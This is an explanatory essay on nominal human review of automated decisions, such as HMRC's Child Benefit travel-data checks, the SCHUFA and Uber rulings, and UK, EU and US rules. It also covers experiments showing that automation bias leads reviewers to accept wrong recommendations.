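# Nominal human review of automated decisions: how to detect it and how to protect reviewers who disagree

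## What human review is supposed to do

Governments and companies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who keeps a benefit, which treatment an insurer pays for, which applicant gets an interview and whom the police question. These systems make mistakes, so many laws and company policies require a person to review the result, either before it takes effect or when someone complains. Lawyers and engineers call this human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop". The people who write these rules assume that the reviewer will notice mistakes and be able to correct them.

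### From a travel record to a stopped payment

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, and some who move abroad never report it. In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot to find them, described in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The Home Office matched airline data against HMRC's list of claimants and passed on details of those who appeared to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. Each match served as a recommendation, meaning an output of an automated system that someone must accept or change. The officer who handled it was the reviewer, the person a rule or policy assigns to check recommendations.

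Airline data record an intention to travel, so a passenger who cancels a trip can still appear to have left. The officer therefore also checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which holds employers' payroll returns, for signs that the claimant had a UK job during or after the supposed absence. If there was a job, the officer dropped the match and the payments continued. Dropping a match was an override, meaning a decision that departs from the recommendation, whether or not the departure is right. Otherwise HMRC opened an enquiry, which immediately stopped the payments and triggered a letter asking the claimant for proof of residence. An eligible parent therefore lost the money before they could make their case.

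### Four possible results

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept or override it. When the recommendation is to stop a payment, the four combinations have the following results.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | An ineligible claimant's payment stops, as it would have without review | An ineligible claimant keeps the payment; the review has added an error |
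| **Recommendation is wrong** | An eligible claimant loses the payment, as would have happened without review | An eligible claimant keeps the payment; the review has removed an error |

A reviewer changes the outcome only by overriding the system's recommendation, which corrects an error if the recommendation was wrong and introduces one if it was right. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the false override rate, *f*, is the share of right recommendations that they override. If the system produces *W* wrong recommendations and *R* right ones, review removes *cW* errors and adds *fR*.

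Because a decent system is right far more often than it is wrong, a small *f* can cancel the benefit of a large *c*. Suppose that 50 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of them removes 25 errors, but overriding just 4% of the 950 correct ones adds 38, so the total rises from 50 to 63. Whether claimants are worse off also depends on how serious each error is, since leaving a family without income for two months may do more harm than an overpayment that the treasury can reclaim. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, treats detecting errors as a less demanding aim than "synergy", in which the overseer corrects bad outputs and also leaves good ones alone.

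By a rough count from the audit figures, 12 of every 100 matches that HMRC investigated in the pilot ended at the payroll check, and 54 ended with HMRC confirming that the claimant was ineligible. The other 34 or so were eligible claimants whose payments HMRC had stopped. The override rate (overrides divided by all recommendations reviewed) was thus 12%. The catch rate was at most 26% (12 out of 46), and only that high if all 12 people whom officers let through were eligible. The false override rate is unknown because HMRC opened no enquiry into the claims it had let through. This count assumes that HMRC's final findings were correct. It also treats each match as a recommendation to stop paying, because HMRC did stop payments, although it would probably call a match a reason to ask questions.

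The payroll check caught at most a quarter of the errors, but HMRC found that it was still useful after taking it away. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the full rollout in August 2025 but ended up with temporary staff. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By October it had opened 23,794 enquiries. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of these cases involved ineligible claimants, while 59%, or roughly 14,000, involved people whom HMRC either confirmed as eligible or removed from the enquiries after bringing back a simpler payroll check. People in Northern Ireland who flew out and came home through Ireland and over the land border appeared in the data never to have returned.

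The drop from 54% to 38% reflects more than the missing check. The Home Office had also searched five years of travel instead of one, and HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. But the missing check clearly did cause the problem for some claimants. A supermarket worker told The Detail, in *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, that his payroll records would have shown that he was living in the UK, but HMRC wanted him to fill in a 70-question form.

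### Before, afterwards, and over the whole system

The payroll check in the pilot took place before a payment stopped. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers this the stage when a reviewer can do the most good, because the harm has not yet happened. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that the reviewer needs enough time and an interface that allows a timely intervention.

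Review on request comes after the decision has taken effect, and it starts only if the affected person asks. Claimants in the 2025 rollout were in this position. Those who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions. Among claimants eventually found eligible, HMRC had closed about 76% of cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so some families waited months. Such review can correct a decision, but it misses everyone who lacks the time or knowledge to ask for it, and even those whose requests succeed have already gone weeks without income.

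Someone can also supervise the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor aggregate results and retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while a system designer monitors whether the model's accuracy drifts over many cases. An HMRC officer reviewing matches could not have restored the payroll check, because dropping it was a decision about the process. HMRC made that decision at an operational level, with no formal risk assessment and no single senior official answerable for the scheme. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the start of the process, gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before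 suspending payments, and initially capped new cases at 50 a week.

### What the rules ask for, and two objections

Legislators have mostly written rules about individual decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about disputed risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare.

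Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. They follow the model of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and twelve of the twenty give the affected person a right to ask for human intervention afterwards. Another fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision wherever the likely impact is high. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which broadly means that the reviewer understands the system, can disagree with it and weighs other information. None defines "meaningful" precisely, so regulators and courts have to work out a test. Green found the documents by searching legislation, scholarship and news, so his counts are better evidence of which kinds of rule exist than of how common each kind is.

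His first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these rules require. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also wrongly override automated advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often rejected risk-score recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Green is not surprised that review fails, since agencies usually buy a system because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

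The evidence is more mixed than the strongest form of the objection suggests. Green himself cites an evaluation of the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he calls it an open empirical question how far better training and design could improve performance. His survey of the research does support the view that nobody should assume review works in a given office until someone has tested it there.

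The second objection is that a review requirement shields the people who choose the system. If a rule treats the reviewer as the safeguard, an agency can feel justified in adopting a poor system and can blame the reviewer when it fails. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green finds similar reasoning in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose in a courtroom if it is not allowed to change any sentence.

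This argument would hold even if reviewers became good at the task, because accurate review of a system that ought not to exist makes that system harder to oppose. Green supports it with individual cases, which show that officials and judges do reason this way, but not how often a review requirement leads an agency to buy a system it would otherwise have rejected. He wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

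### Four conditions for effective review

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They derive four conditions from what a person needs in order to do that, and hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all of them.

A reviewer must have the power to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. Australia's welfare system had something close to one. Until April 2022, officials had to reduce or cancel a job seeker's payment if they found that the person had persistently failed, without a reasonable excuse, to meet obligations such as job searches. Parliament then amended the law to let officials decide whether to do so. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints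 about Australian federal agencies, found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that the agencies involved had not changed the computer system to match. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, payments still ended as soon as an official recorded the failure.

The officers did have to decide whether the job seeker had an excuse. But they did not ask the new question, whether cancellation was right in that person's circumstances, and the process had no separate step for it between the record and the cancellation. The system cancelled the payments of 964 people in this way, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. The payment was ordinarily between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, against an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

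Reviewers must have enough information about the case, the system and the available remedies to tell when and how to step in, though they do not need perfect knowledge. HMRC's temporary staff did not have enough, because their task did not include checking the payroll record that would have exposed many false matches.

*Agency.* Sterz and colleagues call this condition self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Most of their examples concern the reviewer's own state, such as lack of sleep or an uneventful job so boring that attention drifts. The EDPS calls the condition agency and focuses on the employer, because operators who fear the consequences of overriding the system will not do so. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Job-centre advisers had formal authority to change the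 category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

*Fitting intentions.* The reviewer must want to prevent harm, while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. The EDPS finds this missing in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many passed notices on without checking them properly.

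For Sterz and colleagues, moral responsibility consists of the first three conditions together. A reviewer who lacks any of them is therefore not morally responsible for the harm, whatever their formal role, which makes Green's complaint about blame more precise. The scheme is less useful for measurement because it comes from conceptual analysis and requires "sufficient" power and knowledge without fixing an amount. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. They differ from Green in emphasis, warning against giving up on oversight before anyone has said clearly what it requires. Much of that disagreement is about access to information, and whether any training or screen design can give a reviewer enough of it to judge a system that usually predicts better than the reviewer does.

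The four conditions make it possible to say what has gone wrong in a particular office. Review is nominal when it exists on paper but has little or no effect on which decisions are made, because one or more of the conditions fail in practice. A failed condition does not always make review nominal. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admission system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This reviewer fails the condition of fitting intentions but changes many decisions, all for the worse.

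## How the law tells real review from a signature

Whether a decision is lawful can depend on whether human review of it is real or nominal. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, quotes this wording in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*. The article doesn't cover decisions in which a person takes part, and on a literal reading, one click on an "approve" button would count as taking part.

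### What an organisation gains by claiming review

An organisation in the EU may make a fully automated decision of this kind only under one of three exceptions, which the law firm Mills & Reeve lists as contract, legal obligation and consent in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Even then, the organisation must protect the person's interests, and two of the exceptions explicitly require it to let the person contest the decision with a human. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the EU's highest court reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A company that can say its staff make the decisions does not need an exception.

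In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public agencies may use automated risk selection without specific legislation, provided they first examine the risk of discrimination and someone then assesses the selected cases with "meaningful human intervention". If the decision is fully automated, the agency needs specific legislation.

The same regulator doubted that the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, met this condition. The authority repeats the concern in its published response: meaningful review did not always follow an automated selection, or the authority had not yet been able to prove that it did. The second possibility matters as much as the first, because an office that reviews carefully but keeps no evidence of it will struggle to convince a regulator.

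Few British businesses report making fully automated decisions. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the ICO, cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of businesses that handle digitised personal data said they did, rising to 10% among large firms. Many businesses classify their systems as "decision support". The ICO infers that full automation is rare because many systems retain some human involvement, but this inference is weak because businesses choose the label themselves and gain from it. The ICO also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Respondents could count either reopening a case file or glancing at a score as checking.

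### The regulators' test

European data protection authorities set out the usual test in joint guidelines revised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the system's output without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

The Dutch regulator tried to turn this into practical advice in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft that drew on the guidelines, court decisions and its staff's experience. It announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm never received. HMRC's payroll check was this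 kind of review.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and passes the scores to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. The dispute reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

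The CJEU held that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. It rejected the argument that SCHUFA only prepares a decision and the bank makes it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's warning that counting only the bank's act would create a "risk of circumventing" Article 22 and a gap in legal protection.

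The decisive evidence was a statement that a poor score led lenders to refuse "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the CJEU took this from the Wiesbaden court's description. The phrase describes a pattern of outcomes but is not a measured rate, and the CJEU did not say how heavily lenders have to rely on the score. It also doesn't show whether loan officers reviewed the files. Officers who never opened a file would refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, but so would officers who studied each file and found that the score was usually right.

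The difference hardly matters for SCHUFA's own liability, because the judgment concerns the weight of the score, but it matters a great deal for an organisation that relies on human review. In a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the Dutch government reads the judgment as covering decisions that depend mainly on an automated score, even if a person takes the final decision. It adds that the regulator's advice on risk selection is consistent with this reading. The two positions are compatible only if the reviewer's own assessment carries real weight. A reviewer who has full authority to disagree but in practice lets the score determine the outcome would not take the decision outside Article 22.

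### Uber: when the review itself is symbolic

In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human reviews directly. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain data about themselves, had brought a case over Uber's dismissal of drivers in Portugal and the United Kingdom. Uber argued that it had a human in the loop. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* that the court found on the facts that the reviews were "only a symbolic act".

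The court decided this case on facts about the reviews themselves, whereas SCHUFA was decided on what usually followed a score. Evidence about the reviews is much harder for an outsider to get. A rejected borrower might learn from lenders' general practice that a bad score usually leads to refusal, but only Uber knew who had looked at a driver's file and what they did with it. The Amsterdam court also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its algorithmic decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

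In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber a far larger sum, €824,990,000, in a separate case. Uber had automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or who had low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers properly. Mills & Reeve puts it at almost 2% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025. Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed.

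The French regulator, which worked on the Uber case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the company's driver suspensions. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* adds that the authority accepted that Uber could introduce human review but insisted that it be effective and capable of changing the outcome. The fine shows how expensive an unlawful automated decision can be, but it is less useful for judging how minimal a review must be before it stops counting, because by the regulator's account there was no review to judge.

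### The UK's new articles

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and has now loosened its rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. They do not apply to decisions made before that date, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026).

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts these decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation may fully automate most other significant decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and give them human intervention if they ask for it. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation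 which kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

A British company thus has less to gain than a French one from claiming that a human reviewed its decisions, because the claim usually frees it only from the duty to provide the safeguards, not from a prohibition. British companies still have a prohibition to avoid mainly when their systems use sensitive data.

The ICO published its draft interpretation on 31 March 2026. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), it gives five criteria, which it does not treat as exhaustive. The person should:

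- review the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer has to meet the criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checked had no human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision. In HMRC's 2025 rollout, letting parents prove residence after their payments had stopped could not have met this requirement, although a similar procedure might serve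 as an Article 22C safeguard.

Of the ICO's criteria, "actual impact on the outcome" comes closest to a requirement about results, but the ICO can hardly mean it literally. If it did, a decision would count as solely automated whenever a conscientious reviewer agreed with a correct recommendation, because the reviewer would have changed nothing. It makes more sense to ask whether the reviewer would have changed the decision if it had been wrong. The answer depends on the reviewer's catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations they correct), which the ICO does not ask organisations to estimate.

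In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a human resources manager issues a warning after reviewing the data. The ICO does not say whether the manager asked about reasons for the lateness, such as a broken-down train, or has ever decided against a warning. The example therefore fits a manager who approves every flag just as well as one who considers each case.

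The five criteria mostly concern the reviewer's power and information, two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. They do not cover workload or what happens to staff who disagree. They are also narrower than the Dutch guidance, because a reviewer might satisfy the ICO by weighing the data that the system used, while the Dutch regulator also expects reviewers to consider what the system left out.

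### What the ICO found in recruitment

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers who took part voluntarily, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Most told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported decisions. But in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on the exercise, the ICO concludes from the evidence it saw that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

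The tools typically analyse written applications or skills tests and give each candidate a "fit" score, using weights the recruiter has set for qualities such as adaptability. Employers required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and pick candidates for the next stage by hand. The employers regarded this as human involvement, but they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

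In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager everyone's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A recruiter does meet the test by going through every candidate's score and answers, with CVs also available, before deciding.

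A single hiring round can therefore contain both real and nominal review, with the nominal kind going to the candidates the tool has marked down. A manager who reads only green files may well catch a weak candidate whom the tool overrated, but has almost no chance of catching a strong one whom it marked red. The employer could point to plenty of overrides among the green candidates even though a wrongly rejected applicant had no effective review.

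These findings are good evidence that the problem exists but weaker evidence of how common it is, because the employers volunteered and the ICO uses words like "most" and "frequently" without giving counts. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British human resources and talent professionals reported automating rejections entirely. That is hard to reconcile with the 1% of businesses that report automated decisions, though the samples differ and people in recruitment departments mostly work for larger organisations.

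The ICO acknowledges that employers buy these tools to save human labour, so carefully reviewing every rejected application reduces the saving. It says employers can either do this review or treat the decisions as automated and apply the Article 22C safeguards.

### A draft, and a code still to come

The ICO's interpretation is not yet final. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in August the law firm Arnold & Porter still expected the final guidance that summer (*The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026). The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September. The summer date appears to have slipped, because the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as still to be delivered.

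Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice, which Arnold & Porter do not expect to take effect before 2027. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on 9 November. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, as will the regulator when enforcing the law. Breaches of the underlying rules can already cost up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

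### The AI Act and American state law

The test in data protection law is whether a person took a real part in a particular decision. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, also regulates the system and the organisation around it. Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

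Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article does not define "support", but it could include the time and backing that the ICO's five criteria omit. The organisation must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Neither article requires anyone to show that the overseers actually resist automation bias.

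Organisations do not have to comply with these duties yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California's privacy regulations resemble Article 22 in structure. They impose duties on businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in areas such as employment and lending. These duties do not apply where human involvement is genuine, which means the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until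 1 January 2027 to comply.

Arizona has taken a narrower approach in health insurance. Under House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review a claim or prior authorisation request before the insurer denies it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The insurer therefore cannot automate the denial and offer safeguards instead. A regulator must still work out how to tell whether a director who agrees with the software has exercised independent judgement.

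### What the rules leave unmeasured

The table compares the four general sets of rules.

| Rules | What the reviewer must have or do | What the organisation must record | Measured result for the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as European regulators read it | Authority and competence to change the decision; consideration of all relevant data; real influence on the result | No set format, but it must be able to demonstrate compliance | None |
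| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's draft guidance | Authority, discretion and training; review of the relevant data for every person, before the decision applies | How the person was involved | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and support; the means to disregard, reverse or stop | The system's automatic logs, for at least six months | None |
| California's privacy regulations | Ability to interpret the output; analysis of it and other relevant information; authority to change the decision | The definition of human involvement includes no record | None |

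One reason to write the rules this way is that a court usually has one applicant in front of it and can ask whether the person who handled that application had authority and looked at the evidence. A catch rate is measured over hundreds of decisions, so it cannot settle whether a particular one received proper attention. But because the rules leave out catch rates, a trained and authorised reviewer could open every file, miss every error and still satisfy most of these requirements.

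The Dutch regulator came closest to filling the gap. As PPC Land reports in *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the regulator's draft suggested that organisations monitor how often reviewers reject the system's output and test reviewers with misleading data. Both suggestions were advice, and the draft set no minimum result for reviewers.

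## Why attentive reviewers still accept wrong recommendations

Trained reviewers with the power to disagree still approve mistakes, partly because of automation bias. Sometimes, though, nothing on the screen contradicts the output, or the reviewer has lost the skill to notice a contradiction. These causes are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a confirmed diagnosis.

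### An answer seen first

People who see an answer before working out their own tend to treat it as a starting point. They move away from it too little and look for evidence that confirms it. Psychologists call this anchoring.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how far wrong suggestions can sway experts. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

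| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a catch rate, but a little stricter, because radiologists got no credit for replacing one wrong category with another. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), yet they still missed more than half of the errors. The experiment had no unaided readings, so some of the gap may come from right suggestions improving accuracy rather than wrong ones reducing it.

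It also can't show that anchoring was the cause. A radiologist might follow a wrong suggestion because it came first, because the system seemed reliable, or because the suggestion made a careful look feel unnecessary. One way to separate these explanations is to have people make a judgment before they see the output, a technique called cognitive forcing. If anchoring is the main problem, this should help a great deal.

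Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, ran that test with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers described the AI as 96% accurate, then lowered its actual accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. A randomly chosen half of the participants saw the AI's answer before classifying each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

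Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy in that block equals the share of wrong recommendations that physicians rejected. Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation first rejected 65%, while those who had judged first rejected 52%. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit less likely.

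The second group's unaided answers did not get worse over the four blocks, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the answers physicians gave with the AI's help. In the last block, physicians who had judged first lost more right answers than they gained when they revised their answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence in their first judgements had dropped by the third block, while their trust in the AI dropped clearly only by the fourth. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

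Review did not help in the first block either. The AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so the physicians overrode between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of its errors they caught.

Schlicker and colleagues had expected judging first to work, partly because of a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI. But an earlier trial with medical students, cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), found that cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors. The technique may work for some tasks, but an employer can't assume it will work for its own.

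### Attention when errors are rare

If a system errs once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who handles 50 a day will see one wrong recommendation roughly every four weeks. Checking the other 999 carefully changes no decisions, and a colleague who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Reviewers need unusual discipline to keep checking carefully under those conditions.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a formal model to show that people gain less from making an effort as the system improves, so a very accurate system can lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs, and those with the better system assessed the applicants less accurately. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a related conclusion by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, that the more reliable the system is, the more it costs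 an organisation to motivate people to oversee it.

In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Such inattention is harder to see in office work, so researchers at the University of Nottingham used eye-tracking cameras. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on their pilot study, in which ten readers interpreted a test set of 60 mammography cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark.

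The median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers without AI and 39% with it. Readers could therefore find most of the cancers the tool missed, but many failed to do so when they had the tool. They also looked at these images slightly less with AI, making 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47 without it. A drop that small is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Some readers probably looked at the right spot and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it.

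The same readers handled false alarms better. They cleared 39% of the healthy images that the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they read the images without AI. In one example, the tool gave three areas of a normal mammogram suspicion scores between 10 and 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six without AI to two with it. The low scores may have reassured them. More generally, a false alarm gives the reviewer a specific place to check, while nothing prompts them to look for something the tool missed.

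This difference also matters outside medicine. An officer reviewing benefit claims that a system has flagged at least knows which claims to doubt. But when a hiring tool puts a strong candidate at the bottom of a list of hundreds, the manager has to search the list to find the mistake, and the ICO's recruitment inquiry found that managers often didn't.

### Errors that leave no sign on the screen

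Even an attentive reviewer needs information that distinguishes a wrong recommendation from a right one. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe their experiment in which participants had little such information. The participants, 292 students at ETH Zurich, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose the two sets of estimates to be almost identical and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

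When participants had to hand over the decision completely, 66% preferred the model. When they could adjust its estimate, the share rose by 7 percentage points, so having a human in the loop made people more willing to use the algorithm. Their adjustments lowered accuracy overall, but the loss was not statistically significant for predictions that followed the model's advice. The paper's subtitle, "Increasing Uptake, but Decreasing Accuracy", therefore sounds more certain about the loss of accuracy than the result for algorithms supports.

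Most worryingly, participants were less likely to adjust an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did adjust a bad one, they tended to change it less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed as an emergency brake. This is probably because a short profile doesn't show when the model is badly wrong. If a student looks strong on paper but failed the test, the reviewer will overestimate the score just as the model does.

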